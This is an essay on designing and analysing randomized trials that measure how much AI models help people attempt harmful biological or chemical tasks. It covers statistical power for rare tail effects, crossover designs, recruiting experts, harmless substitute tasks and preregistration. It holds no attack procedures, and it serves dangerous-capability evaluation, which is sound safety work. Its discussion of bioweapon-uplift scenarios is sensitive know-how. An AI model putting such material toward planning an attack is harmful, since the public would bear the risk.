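Most of the trials described so far were too small to show how uplift differs between people. Researchers can calculate beforehand how large a trial needs to be. They choose an effect size that would worry them and work out the trial's statistical power, the probability of detecting an effect of that size if it exists. Many aim for 80 percent power, which means accepting a one in five chance of missing the effect.

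If the argument about the tail is right, the effect to look for is a large gain among a few people. Suppose AI raises the chance of success at a harmful task from 10 to 50 percent for 1 percent of participants, and makes no difference to the rest, who succeed 1 percent of the time either way. These invented numbers illustrate how hard such an effect is to find.

### How a fivefold effect shrinks in the average

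Each group contributes to the overall success rate in proportion to its size:

*success without AI = 0.01 × 10% + 0.99 × 1% = 1.09%*

*success with AI = 0.01 × 50% + 0.99 × 1% = 1.49%*

AI made 1 percent of participants five times as likely to succeed, but the other 99 percent gained nothing, so the average effect is 0.4 percentage points and the risk ratio is 1.37.

To find out how many people a trial needs, researchers often use a standard approximation. A version of it appears in the plan for a fertility trial, *Gonadotropin therapy in idiopathic hypogonadal non-obstructive azoospermia (APHRODITE Groups 3–4)*. If *p₀* is the success rate without AI and *p₁* is the rate with it, then 80 percent power at the usual 5 percent significance level requires:

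*people per arm = 7.85 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²*

The part in square brackets measures how much the results vary by chance. The formula divides by the square of the effect, so an effect half as large takes roughly four times as many people to detect.

In the example, the trial would need about 12,500 people per arm. We would expect 136 successes without AI and 186 with it. Chance typically moves the gap between the arms by about 18, so the trial would usually detect the expected gap of 50. If the researchers could recruit from the affected group alone, they would need about 17 people per arm. The approximation underestimates the number needed for groups this small, and Fisher's exact test would need roughly two dozen per arm.

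A small trial may include nobody from the affected 1 percent. An arm of 77 people, the size of the AI arm in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, has a 46 percent chance (0.99⁷⁷) of missing them entirely. If it does, the AI arm's results would be the same even if AI made everyone in the affected group certain to succeed.

The table shows how quickly the problem eases as the affected group grows, with the success rates unchanged.

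| Share of participants whom AI helps | Risk ratio for the whole trial | People needed per arm | Chance that an arm of 77 contains none of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.37 | 12,500 | 46% |
| 5% | 2.38 | 930 | 2% |
| 10% | 3.11 | 360 | Under 0.1% |
| 25% | 4.08 | 115 | Almost zero |
| 100% | 5.00 | 17 | Zero |

With 77 people per arm, a trial would reach 80 percent power only if about a third of its participants gained this much. Existing studies are no larger than that, and many are far smaller. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares studies of uplift in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, lists a laboratory study by Anthropic with 8 people. An arm of five people, as in the Los Alamos pilot, would have a 95 percent chance of including no one from a group that makes up 1 percent of the population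 sampled.

### When hardly anyone succeeds

A trial can also lose power because its task is too hard. Hong and colleagues expected 18.8 percent of people with only the internet to complete the three core tasks, compared with 40.4 percent of those with AI. They calculated that about 75 people per arm would give them 90 percent power with the one-sided test they planned. A two-sided test would have needed about 89 per arm.

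The tasks were much harder than the researchers had assumed in their simulations. They had assumed that, without AI, 58.5 percent of people would assemble the DNA and 42 percent would produce the virus. The actual figures were 18 and 12 percent, even though the researchers had lowered the passing threshold for the virus before they knew who had used AI. Only 6.6 percent of the internet group completed all three core tasks.

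Hong and colleagues then recalculated the power using this lower base rate and found that the trial had about 36 percent power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73 percent to detect one of 3. An odds ratio is the odds of success with AI divided by the odds without it. At a base rate of 6.6 percent, an odds ratio of 2 raises success to about 12 percent, so the trial would have missed a near doubling about two times in three. An odds ratio of 3 raises it to about 17 percent.

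The effect in the original plan also had an odds ratio of about 3, so the low base rate alone reduced the trial's power to detect it from 90 percent to a little over 70 percent. The true figures may be lower still, because the researchers switched to Fisher's exact test, which is stricter than the test they had planned, when they saw how few people had succeeded.

Success rates were higher on the individual tasks, so Active Site considers them more sensitive. By the formula above, detecting an odds ratio of 2 takes about 130 people per arm at a base rate of 50 percent and about 400 at 6.6 percent.

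Romero-Severson and colleagues seem to recommend the opposite, which is to use tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI, because a task that most of the control group finishes leaves little room for uplift. The better choice depends on how AI changes the success rate. If AI adds ten percentage points, a hard task is better, because detecting a rise from 1 to 11 percent takes about 85 people per arm, while detecting a rise from 45 to 55 percent takes about 390. If AI doubles the success rate, a hard task is much worse, because detecting a rise from 1 to 2 percent takes about 2,300 people per arm, while detecting a rise from 20 to 40 percent takes about 80.

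Researchers rarely know in advance which pattern to expect, so they at least need a good estimate of the base rate. Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilot studies to estimate it. A small pilot can be very misleading. If the true base rate is 5 percent, a pilot with 20 people has a 36 percent chance of producing no successes.

### When nobody succeeds

Suppose all 77 people in an AI arm fail. If each has a probability *r* of success, the chance of this happening is (1 − *r*)⁷⁷, which is 5 percent when *r* is about 3.8 percent. The trial therefore rules out success rates above 3.8 percent with 95 percent confidence, but it cannot rule out lower ones. For any number of people *n*, the highest rate that fits is:

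*upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)*

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derived this limit for small medical trials, where doctors might conclude that a treatment is safe because nobody has yet had a side effect. For more than about 30 people, a shortcut called the rule of three, 3/*n*, gives nearly the same answer, here 3.9 percent. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends this rule and advises asking how thoroughly and for how long researchers looked for an event. The length of an uplift trial matters because someone who fails for eight weeks might succeed in a year.

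A limit of 3.8 percent is not reassuring when success would be catastrophic. If each of the 300 malicious novices in the earlier headcount had a 3.8 percent chance of success, we would expect about 11 successful attacks. To rule out the 1 in 1,000 chance used in that headcount, researchers would need to see about 3,000 people try the task with AI and all fail.

The limit is even higher in the small trials with experts. None of the 12 biologists who used Claude Mythos Preview in Anthropic's virus trial wrote a complete procedure, but the true rate among similar biologists could be as high as 22 percent.

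Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest putting about 100 people in the AI arm to detect uplift that occurs 1 percent of the time. By the same arithmetic, an arm of 100 has only a 63 percent chance of producing even one such success, and about 300 people are needed for a 95 percent chance. A single success would also not prove uplift, because that person might have succeeded without AI.

The rule of three puts an upper limit on the average success rate, not the rate within a particular group. If 1 percent of people were certain to succeed with AI and everyone else were certain to fail, the average success rate would be 1 percent, well within the limit. A trial with 77 failures therefore provides almost no evidence about what a group that small could do.

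### Comparing people with different training

If researchers suspect that people with a certain trait, such as laboratory training, gain the most from AI, they can test whether AI's effect differs between people with and without that trait. Statisticians call this difference an interaction. It is hard to measure because each of the two effects is already a difference between two averages, and all four averages contain random error.

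Reichmann, LaValley and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of misspecifying the distribution of a prognostic factor*, worked out how this error depends on the rarity of the trait. If *N* people take part, half of them in each arm, and a share *p* has the trait, then:

*variance of the estimated difference between the two effects = 4σ² / [p(1 − p)N]*

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the outcome. The variance of the estimated average effect for the whole trial is 4*σ*²/*N*, so estimating the difference with equal precision takes 1/[*p*(1 − *p*)] times as many people. That is 4 times as many if half the participants have the trait, 11 times if a tenth do, and about 100 times if 1 percent do. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* tells researchers to expect a factor of about 4, which is too low if the trait is uncommon or the difference is smaller than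 the average effect. Detecting a difference half the size of the average effect would multiply the number of people needed by another four.

Even experienced researchers can overlook this. The fertility trial planned to recruit about 860 people, enough for 80 percent power to detect an average effect of ten percentage points. According to its plan, this would also be enough to detect a ten-point difference in effect between two groups of patients. By Reichmann and colleagues' formula, the trial would have only about 30 percent power to detect that difference, even if the groups were the same size. If the true difference were ten points and the trial found a significant one, its estimate would probably be too large by at least a third, because smaller estimates would not be significant.

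When an effect is concentrated in a few people, however, comparing subgroups can require fewer participants than comparing whole arms. In the worked example, the average effect is 0.4 percentage points, but the affected group gains 40 points more than everyone else. If researchers knew who belonged to that group, they would need about 1,700 people per arm instead of 12,500, because each arm would include about 17 people from the group, enough to detect a difference that large. Recruiting a higher proportion of those people would reduce the required total further.

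This only works if the researchers choose the right trait and estimate its frequency correctly. If they plan for a tenth of participants to have it but only a twentieth do, power falls from 80 to about 53 percent. Reichmann and colleagues found that fixing the number of people recruited from each group prevents this loss.

### Searching for subgroups afterwards

Researchers who do not know which trait matters may be tempted to test many, especially after a null result. Even if AI's effect is the same for everyone, 20 independent tests at the 5 percent level have a 64 percent chance of producing at least one false positive.

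The problem is common in medicine. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guide to a widely used standard for reporting trials, cites a survey in which 35 of 50 trial reports analyzed subgroups, but only 42 percent of those 35 tested for an interaction. In a survey of surgical trials, researchers had not planned 91 percent of the subgroup analyses in advance.

A researcher who skips the interaction test can easily mistake a difference in significance for a difference in effect. In Hong and colleagues' trial, each standard deviation of reasoning ability multiplied the odds of growing cells successfully by 1.95 in the internet arm and by 1.84 in the AI arm. These figures are nearly equal, and a direct comparison gave a P value of 0.90. But only the internet arm's figure was statistically significant (P = 0.020, versus P = 0.075 in the AI arm), so someone who looked only at significance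 might conclude that AI made reasoning less important.

*Principles and Guidelines* advises researchers to name their subgroups before the trial. It also recommends a significance threshold of 0.5 percent for new claims that AI causes an effect. That threshold prevents many false positives but makes real effects easier to miss. With it, the worked example would need about 21,000 people per arm.

The guidelines also suggest planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when no better estimate exists. At the stricter threshold, this requires 170 to 300 people per arm. The diluted effect in the worked example is 0.035 standard deviations, and even the larger of these trials would have about a 1 percent chance of detecting it. These rules may suit a trial of whether AI makes office workers more productive, but they are poor for ruling out a rare danger.

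A better approach is to treat a promising subgroup as a reason to run another trial. *Interaction analysis of subgroup effects in randomized trials* recommends that when several kinds of interaction test agree, researchers should run a new trial with a sample size based on that subgroup. However, *The hazards of chasing subgroups in neutral stroke trials* notes that medical researchers seldom plan a trial's size around a subgroup because it requires so many more people.

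### The highest scores are the hardest to measure

When graders score participants' work on a scale, researchers can compare the best performers in each arm. For example, they might compare the 99th percentile with AI to the 99th percentile without it. This looks like a direct way to study the tail, but high percentiles are imprecise. In a large sample, the variance of an estimated percentile is approximately:

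*variance = q(1 − q) / (n f²)*

Here *q* is 0.99 for the 99th percentile, *n* is the number of people, and *f* is the height of the distribution's curve at that percentile. Few people score far out in the tail, so the curve is low there and the variance is large. If scores follow a normal distribution, estimating the 95th percentile as precisely as the mean takes about 4.5 times as many people, and estimating the 99th takes about 14 times as many.

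An arm of 77 people would contain, on average, less than one person above the 99th percentile. With two such arms, the 95 percent interval for the difference in means would extend about 0.3 standard deviations on either side of the estimate. The interval for the difference at the 99th percentile would extend roughly 1.2 standard deviations each way, though the approximation behind that figure is unreliable with so few people.

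Skewed scores make this much worse. If the logarithms of the scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the factors rise from 4.5 and 14 to about 26 and 310. A trial that measured the harm a plan could cause might well produce scores like these, since a few terrorist attacks account for much of the harm in the historical record.

A difference between percentiles can also mislead about who gained. Suppose three people would score 1, 2 and 3 respectively without AI, and 3, 1 and 2 with it. The distribution of scores is identical in both cases, so every percentile is unchanged, but AI raised the worst performer's score by two points, making them the best, and lowered the other two by a point each.

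### How many people did AI help?

Each participant in an ordinary two-arm trial works either with AI or without it, so even with random assignment, nobody can observe how that person would have done in the other arm.

The missing results still have to be consistent with the success rates in the two arms, and this sets limits. Ciocănea-Teodorescu, Gabriel and Sjölander (2025), in *Sensitivity analysis for the probability of benefit in randomized controlled trials*, give the limits for a trial that records only success or failure:

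*max(0, p₁ − p₀) ≤ share of people helped ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀)*

A person counts as helped if they would fail without AI and succeed with it. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 55.3 percent of people grew cells successfully without AI and 68.8 percent with it. The share of people helped is at least 13.5 percent, the difference between the two rates, and at most 44.7 percent, the share who would fail without AI. The table shows three ways of dividing 100 participants that match both success rates.

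| What would happen to each person | AI helped as few as possible | Results with and without AI unrelated | AI helped as many as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail without AI, succeed with it | 13.5 | 30.8 | 44.7 |
| Succeed without AI, fail with it | 0 | 17.3 | 31.2 |
| Succeed either way | 55.3 | 38.0 | 24.1 |
| Fail either way | 31.2 | 13.9 | 0 |

If AI never made anyone fail, the share helped would be exactly 13.5 percent. But the models in this trial often gave wrong advice, so they may have misled some people who would otherwise have succeeded. These limits also treat the observed success rates as exact, but the difference between the arms was not statistically significant, so the real range is wider, and AI may have helped nobody.

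The middle column is also unlikely to be right, because someone who can grow cells without AI is presumably more likely than others to manage it with AI. Ciocănea-Teodorescu and colleagues suggest trying different strengths for this connection and seeing how the answer changes. For example, suppose the odds of succeeding with AI are ten times as high for people who would succeed without it as for people who would fail. AI would then have helped about 20 percent of participants and harmed about 6 percent. We can't tell from the success rates in the two arms whether ten is the right number.

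Information about participants can narrow the range. *What's the Harm?* (2022) derives limits on the share of people a treatment harms by calculating them separately for groups with different traits and combining the results. The same method works for the share helped. Suppose a test before the trial had divided participants into a stronger and a weaker half, and success with AI rises from 90 to 98 percent in the stronger half and from 20.6 to 39.6 percent in the weaker half. The overall rates are still 55.3 and 68.8 percent, but AI can have helped at most a tenth of the stronger half, because only a tenth would have failed without it. The upper limit on the share of all participants helped falls from 44.7 to about 25 percent.

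The limits are more useful when few people succeed with AI. Only 5.2 percent of the AI arm completed all three core tasks, so AI could have turned failure into success for at most 5.2 percent of participants, or about 13 percent after allowing for sampling error. That still allows a tail much larger than the 1 percent in the worked example.

With graded scores, researchers can estimate how many participants gained more than a chosen amount, using the method in *Randomization Inference beyond the Sharp Null* (2021). They start from a claim such as "no more than five people gained over two points". They then calculate how often random assignment would produce a gap between the arms as large as the real one, under the pattern of gains most favorable to the claim. If such a gap would be rare, they reject the claim and conclude that at least six people gained over two points. The method can use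 a statistic that is especially sensitive to very large gains.

*The role of randomization inference in unraveling individual treatment effects* (2023) applies such methods to early vaccine trials and argues that they could help researchers recognize a treatment that works very well for some participants, even if its average effect is no better than another treatment's. *Treatment Effect Quantiles in Stratified Randomized Experiments and Matched Observational Studies* (2022) extends them to trials that randomize people within subgroups, and warns that a few extreme gains can make the usual analysis of averages invalid. *Randomization Tests for Distributions of Individual Treatment Effects via Combined Rank Statistics* (2026) explains that these methods do not require scores to follow any particular distribution.

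They would suit OpenAI's ten-point scores better than a trial that records only success or failure. But they cannot identify which people gained, and one or two large gains would be hard to distinguish from good luck. Researchers would have much better evidence about individuals if the same people worked on matched tasks both with and without AI.

### Attackers beyond the range of the data

The most dangerous attackers may be more capable or persistent than anyone in the trial. To estimate their uplift, an analyst has to extend a trend beyond the participants, which makes any error in the trend much larger.

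Hong and colleagues' analysis of reasoning ability shows how much wider the interval becomes far from the average. They estimated that each additional standard deviation of reasoning score multiplied AI's effect on a participant's odds by 0.94, with an interval from 0.39 to 2.27. For someone four standard deviations above average, these factors must be raised to the fourth power, which gives a best estimate of 0.78 and an interval from 0.02 to 27. AI might therefore be almost useless to such a person, or it might multiply their odds by 27 times as much as it does for an average participant.

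Even that range assumes that each standard deviation of ability changes AI's effect by the same factor. Suppose instead that AI helps only people more than three standard deviations above average. About one person in 740 is that capable, so an arm of 77 has a 90 percent chance of including none. The trial would then show no relationship between ability and uplift, and an analyst who extended this flat trend would wrongly conclude that the most capable people gain nothing. A model with a threshold would fit the same data equally well, and no statistical test on those data could show which model was right.

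A larger trial would include more people from the tail, but it would probably still miss the rarest. With 12,500 people per arm, we would expect about 17 in each arm to be more than three standard deviations above the mean. The chance that an arm includes anyone of a type found once in a million people is still only about 1 percent. Clauset and Woodard faced a similar problem in studying the largest terrorist attacks, even with data on more than 13,000 deadly events.

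Attackers may also differ in ways that a trial does not vary. If every participant works alone for eight weeks, adding participants will not reveal what a team could do in a year.

Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend recording mistakes. These records could make an assumption about attackers more credible because they help explain how uplift works. If AI mainly helped participants by supplying facts that any virologist knows, there would be good reason to expect less uplift of that kind among virologists. But AI might help virologists in ways it didn't help novices, and only a study that included virologists could detect this.

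## Designing a trial for skilled and determined users

People with advanced training are scarce and busy, so a trial that recruits them will probably be small. Its designers therefore need to learn more from each participant than they would in a trial with novices. They have several ways to do this, all with drawbacks. They can select people who resemble the attacker they are worried about, compare each participant's performance with and without assistance, give participants time and reasons to persist, and record more than whether they finished the task.

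### Choosing whom to recruit

The trial needs a specific attacker profile, because "an expert" is too vague to recruit from. A more useful profile might be someone who has a master's degree in biology but has never used the technique being tested, works alone on a small budget, can spend six months on the project and uses AI every day. The profile determines whom to recruit, how long the trial should last and which tools participants should have. In the earlier calculations, partly trained people like this had the most to gain.

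Amazon's *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* argues against recruiting skilled people. For its biology scenario, participants needed at least one relevant college course but could not have finished a degree in the subject. The researchers say that including skilled people would inflate the measured effect because they can already plan an attack. That is wrong for a randomized trial, because the control arm contains equally skilled people, and subtracting its results removes whatever they could do anyway. The researchers' better reason is that most developers' safety frameworks are concerned with whether a model enables people who posed no credible threat before, which a trial with experts does not measure. A developer who is also worried about experts needs to test them in a separate trial, or at least as a separate group.

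The simplest way to find skilled people is to recruit by degree or job, which researchers can easily verify. But the best team in Mouton and colleagues' study had little experience in biology, so recruiting by credentials can miss capable people. A pre-test measures ability more directly, though imperfectly. If researchers test a large group and keep the top tenth, and scores follow a bell curve, those people average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean on the pre-test. On the real task, they average only about 0.9 standard deviations above the mean if the pre-test has a correlation of 0.5 with ability at that task, and 1.4 if the correlation is 0.8.

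The pre-test should therefore resemble the real task and separately measure skill with AI, perhaps by asking people to find errors in a model's answer. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends screening participants for experience with AI, but experienced users are not necessarily skilled.

Screening requires a large pool of candidates. Amazon's study invited more than 7,000 people, of whom over 2,000 registered and 527 produced usable plans, even though participants needed only basic training. A trial that keeps the top tenth must also test ten people for each one it selects.

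Researchers may want to include other people as well, so that they can tell whether strong performers gain more. They can oversample strong performers, which means making them a larger share of the trial than of the population, and correct for this afterwards. In the invented example below, strong performers are a tenth of the population but half of the trial.

| Group | Share of population | Share of trial | Gain from AI, in points | Weight for each person |
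|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong performers | 10% | 50% | 20 | 0.2 |
| Everyone else | 90% | 50% | 2 | 1.8 |

The unweighted average gain in this trial is 11 points, which is much higher than the population's average gain. Weighting each person by their group's share of the population divided by its share of the trial gives an average of 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8 points.

Weighting makes the population estimate less precise, because the result depends heavily on the half of participants with large weights. Here, 100 people provide about as much precision as 61 people recruited in proportion to the population, but the trial includes 50 strong performers instead of 10.

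It is less clear which population the weights should represent. If strong performers are a tenth of trained people but half of those who would seriously attempt an attack, the average gain among attackers is 11 points, not 3.8. Nobody knows the true share, so researchers should publish the gain for each group and let readers apply their own weights. Weighting cannot account for groups the trial did not recruit.

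### Comparing people with themselves

A postdoctoral researcher with three years of laboratory experience and a professor with 20 are both experts, but their results could be very different. Such differences add noise to an ordinary two-arm (parallel) trial. A crossover trial removes much of this noise by having everyone work both with and without AI.

In the simplest version, researchers prepare two tasks, X and Y, of similar difficulty. They randomly assign each participant to one of four schedules, which differ in whether the person uses AI first or second and in which task they do first. After a break, participants do the other task under the other condition. Graders score the work without knowing which of it was done with AI. For each person, the researchers subtract the score without AI from the score with it. They average these differences within each schedule, then average the four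 results.

If scores vary equally with and without AI, the number of people needed for a given precision is:

*people in a crossover trial = people in a parallel trial × (1 − r) / 2*

Here *r* is the correlation between a person's two results. The formula divides by two because everyone provides a result in both conditions. It multiplies by (1 − *r*) because subtracting one result from the other removes whatever they have in common, such as general ability. At a correlation of 0.6, a crossover trial with 20 people is as precise as a parallel trial with 100.

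A parallel trial can also reduce noise by adjusting each person's result for their score on a pre-test. This multiplies the number of people needed by 1 − *r*², where *r* is now the correlation between the pre-test and the result. The table compares the options at several correlations.

| Correlation | Parallel trial | Parallel trial adjusted for a pre-test | Crossover trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
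| 0.3 | 100 | 91 | 35 |
| 0.6 | 100 | 64 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 100 | 36 | 10 |

The crossover trial reduces working time by less than it reduces the number of participants, because each person does two tasks. Twenty people would do 40 tasks, compared with 100 in the parallel trial. If each person's two results were unrelated, the crossover trial would need half as many people but the same amount of work.

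The main problem with a crossover trial is that people learn. Suppose AI adds 10 points, practice adds 4 points to everyone's second task, and people who use AI first learn something from it that adds another 6 points when they later work alone. People who start with AI then score 10 − 4 − 6 = 0 points higher with AI than without it, while those who finish with AI score 10 + 4 = 14 points higher. The average is 7 points, when the true effect is 10. Randomizing the order cancels the effect of practice, but the learning carried over from AI still lowers the estimate by 3 points, half of the 6 points it added.

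A break between tasks does little to prevent this, because people do not quickly forget a useful method. Designers also cannot reliably estimate from the data how much learning carried over. At a correlation of 0.6, that estimate has four times the standard error of the estimate of AI's effect. They therefore have to prevent carryover by choosing tasks that need different knowledge. As a check, they can compare the two groups on the first task alone, before anyone has switched, but this amounts to a small parallel trial and is much less precise.

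Another option is to have everyone work without AI first. Amazon's study included a group that wrote a plan without the model for six hours on one day, then spent four hours improving it with the model on another. Nothing learned from the model could affect the first version. But no group spent a second day improving its plan without the model, so the study cannot separate the model's help from the benefit of four more hours. Adding such a group would fix this but would require recruiting more people.

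Unequal difficulty is easier to deal with, because it cancels out if equal numbers of people do each task with AI. Tasks that need different knowledge reduce carried-over learning, but they also tend to lower the correlation that makes the crossover trial efficient. Designers need pilot tests to find a good compromise. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists standardized task libraries among the solutions emerging from its interviews, and a shared set of matched tasks would save each team from repeating this work.

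A crossover trial is less useful when the only outcome measured is success at a very hard task. Most participants may fail both with and without AI, and those who do provide no evidence about which condition is better.

With repeated tasks, though, a crossover trial can help to find people who gain unusually much from AI. Suppose people's true gains have a standard deviation of 10 points, and luck adds random variation to each task's score, also with a standard deviation of 10 points. If each person does one task with AI and one without, only a third of the variance in measured gains comes from true differences between people. With four tasks in each condition, two-thirds does. But if each person has to do eight tasks, the tasks must be short, and some of the work that matters takes months.

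For long projects, a parallel trial with a large group of experts may be better. Researchers can divide participants by training, pre-test score and skill with AI, then randomize within each stratum so that both arms have a similar mix. Hong and colleagues stratified only by whether people preferred morning or afternoon sessions, to manage laboratory space. Chance still produced reasonably even groups because each arm had 76 or 77 novices, but in a trial with 15 experts per arm, one arm could easily receive most of the virologists.

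### Getting participants to persist

Hong and colleagues asked their participants to go to someone else's laboratory every weekday for eight weeks, which few working scientists could do. A trial of experts could spread the same hours over six months, but participants would then have more opportunities to use AI outside the trial.

The available AI models also change during long trials. Hong and colleagues gave the AI arm newly released models partway through, while *Principles and Guidelines* recommends fixing the model version. A real attacker would switch to a better model when one appeared, but a developer deciding whether to release a particular model needs results for that model.

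Money can encourage people to keep trying. Hong and colleagues paid participants by the hour, plus a bonus for completing the protocol. The bonus seems to have rewarded finishing the study rather than succeeding at its tasks. A large prize for success might motivate people more, but only if they think they can win it. At the internet arm's completion rate of 6.6 percent, a $10,000 prize would be worth an average of $660 to each participant. Paying a smaller amount for each completed step would give more people a reason to continue.

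*STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that bonuses may also tempt people to break the rules. Control participants can use commercial AI tools after hours, and people who know each other can share what they learn. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 4 of the 76 people in the internet arm admitted to occasionally using AI. If one in five control participants used it secretly and gained the full benefit, the measured effect would shrink by a fifth, and the trial would need about 1.6 times as many people to detect it. Bonuses should at least be the same in both arms, and researchers should monitor AI use.

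Researchers can also select for persistence. Medical trials sometimes start with a run-in period, in which everyone follows the same routine before randomization and those who drop out do not enter the trial. An uplift trial could begin with two tedious weeks of work without AI. Excluding people who quit after randomization would be a mistake, because AI may affect who quits, and the people remaining in the two arms would no longer be comparable.

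Testing teams instead of individuals would make a trial more realistic, since an ambitious attacker may recruit helpers. But if each team produces one joint result, 40 people in teams of four provide only ten results. Researchers would have to randomize whole teams, because teammates share what they know. A team trial therefore needs either many more people or a crossover design in which each team works both with and without AI.

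Better training in using AI is probably the easiest improvement to make. Hong and colleagues' four-hour course used general examples, and they suggest that future trials could offer more training and repeat it. Participants might practice on the kinds of problems they will face, for example by asking one model to diagnose a failed experiment from a photograph and a second model to check the diagnosis. Everyone should take the course before randomization, so that the arms differ only in access to AI.

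*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), a proposed framework for measuring harmful uplift, recommends reporting results for people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. Comparing these results helps show whether the training worked. If people with AI do worse than AI alone, as novices often did in the biology tests, the trial probably underestimates what a practiced user could achieve.

Participants also need realistic tools in both arms. Hong and colleagues let people read online forums but not post questions, and blocked email and messaging. This isolated the effect of AI, but an attacker could ask a stranger for help under a false pretext. If AI mostly replaces that kind of help, a trial that blocks the help will exaggerate uplift. Letting both arms contact strangers would be more realistic, but the strangers may use AI to answer. The trial could instead employ a specialist who answers a fixed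 number of questions from each participant.

None of this turns paid volunteers into committed attackers. In Amazon's study, participants each received a budget, $7,500 in most scenarios, and a one-page profile of an imagined attacker's life history, path to radicalization and motives. The profile may help people make choices that fit the scenario, and the budget restricts what they can plan. But reading a profile does not give them the will to continue after months of failure, or the fear of arrest that might make them stop.

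An ethical trial must also let people leave. Hong and colleagues told recruits that they could withdraw and still be paid for the time they had worked. The effect on measured uplift is hard to predict. Volunteers may give up before AI can help them, which would make uplift look too small. But if AI helps mainly by keeping discouraged people going, it would help an attacker who would never have given up less than it helps these volunteers.

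### Recording partial progress

When few people finish a task, researchers learn more from how far each person got than from who finished. Suppose graders score everyone's work, the scores follow a bell curve, and AI raises everyone's score by the same small amount. To detect that increase, a trial that records only whether people pass a mark that one in 20 reaches would need about 4.5 times as many participants as one that uses the full scores. This advantage may disappear if AI helps only the few people near the top, so researchers should record both the scores and who passes.

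Partial progress may not predict final success. Before the trial, Hong and colleagues chose an easier milestone for each task in addition to their final success criteria. In two of the five tasks, the milestone and the final result pointed in opposite directions. More people with AI than without it reached the milestone in the DNA task but fewer succeeded, while in the virus task slightly fewer reached the milestone but more succeeded. The differences were small enough to be due to chance, but they are a reason to test whether people who reach a milestone go on to finish.

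Time saved is another useful outcome, especially for experts who would succeed anyway. Comparing only the people who finished would be misleading, because AI might help slower people finish and so raise the average time in the AI arm. Hong and colleagues avoided this by including people who never succeeded and counting their time up to the end of the trial.

Saving time can also raise the chance of success. Suppose each attempt has an independent 5 percent chance of working. An attacker who can make 10 attempts in a year has a 40 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If AI saves enough time for 14 attempts, the chance rises to 51 percent, even though each attempt is no more likely to work.

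Researchers should also count the errors that trained participants catch. The simplest method is to give everyone the same set of AI answers, some with known mistakes, and record which mistakes they find and whether they can correct them. This would test whether training protects people from bad advice, which Esvelt's biologists gave reason to doubt. Finding errors in participants' own conversations is more realistic but much slower. Luca Righetti, a senior researcher on Hong and colleagues' trial, writes for METR that working out how to find wrong advice in hundreds of pages of conversation is still a challenge.

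Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend watching participants directly, to collect data and to keep them safe. Observers need a clear rule for when to step in, because a helpful comment can change the result. They should also record participants' backgrounds in as much detail as the ethics rules allow.

### Deciding in advance what would count

Testing many groups and outcomes makes false positives more likely, so researchers should preregister the trial by publishing a dated plan before collecting data. The plan should specify the single most important subgroup and exactly how the pre-test defines it. Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome before the trial started. They registered their full analysis plan later, but before they knew who had used AI. *Principles and Guidelines* calls for an independent party to confirm that such a plan is complete and predates the data.

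If the plan includes a comparison of top performers, it should specify the percentile. A researcher who can choose afterwards between the 80th, 90th and 95th percentiles has three chances of finding a difference. With 40 participants, the 99th percentile cannot be estimated and even the 90th depends on the best few people, so the 75th or 80th is more sensible.

The plan should also specify which result would change a decision. In Amazon's study, the model counted as providing material uplift only if it improved at least one measure by a statistically significant amount and by at least 10 percent of that measure's range. It had to do so both for plans written with the model from the start and for plans revised with it. A minimum size is sensible because a tiny effect can be statistically significant in a large trial.

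Requiring both kinds of uplift is harder to justify when missing a danger is the greater worry. If each comparison had 80 percent power for a given measure and the two were independent, both would detect a real effect only 64 percent of the time. A model could also be very good at helping people write plans but useless for revising them. Amazon's rule also uses average scores, so a large gain among a few participants might never trigger it.

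A better rule would specify what counts as reassuring. If a gain of 15 points would be alarming, a null result is reassuring only if the whole confidence interval lies below 15. A statistically insignificant result with an interval from −5 to 25 should count as inconclusive. Righetti also recommends registering predictions, which he found a useful reference point for interpreting the laboratory trial's null result.

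### Cost, scarce experts and safe tasks

The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, according to Righetti's account for METR. He compares this with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, two sets of biology questions that researchers use to test models. Most of the trial's costs were fixed, so giving participants another model would have added little to the total. Righetti suggests that AI companies could pool their money to pay for such trials, or that government AI institutes could run them. He thinks the greater obstacle is a shortage of people who can run them well, especially those with operational skills.

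Righetti expects trials with teams of experts to be substantially harder. Experts are harder to recruit than novices, and their success is harder to define because novel research has no established procedure to check results against. The research also needs stricter oversight, since skilled people could produce something dangerous. He still considers such trials feasible, and argues that researchers should begin pilots now because the methods will take several attempts to get right.

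A trial also needs experts to grade the work. Amazon's study used 46 technical specialists and 32 specialists in terrorism, crime or security, though some people may have filled more than one role. Two specialists of each kind assessed each plan, and more joined when they disagreed. In a narrow field, recruiting specialists as participants leaves fewer to grade the work.

An ethics board has to approve the trial, and for this subject its review should cover danger to the public as well as to participants. An ethics board approved the trial by Hong and colleagues. A group of biosecurity, virology and national security experts also advised on the design, considered the risks of publishing and authorized publication. Each funder, including an industry body for AI developers, had a representative in the group but no authority over the design.

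The best protection is to use harmless tasks that require similar skills. Hong and colleagues had participants make a harmless virus and kept the stages separate, so nobody carried out the whole process. This matters more with experts, because an attack plan written by a skilled person might work.

Harmless substitute tasks have weaknesses. Their methods may be better documented, which could help the control arm, the model or both. Testing the stages separately leaves out the work of connecting them, which may be where a capable attacker needs help. Harmless tasks may also avoid the refusals that dangerous ones would trigger, so the trial would measure the model's capabilities but not its safeguards.

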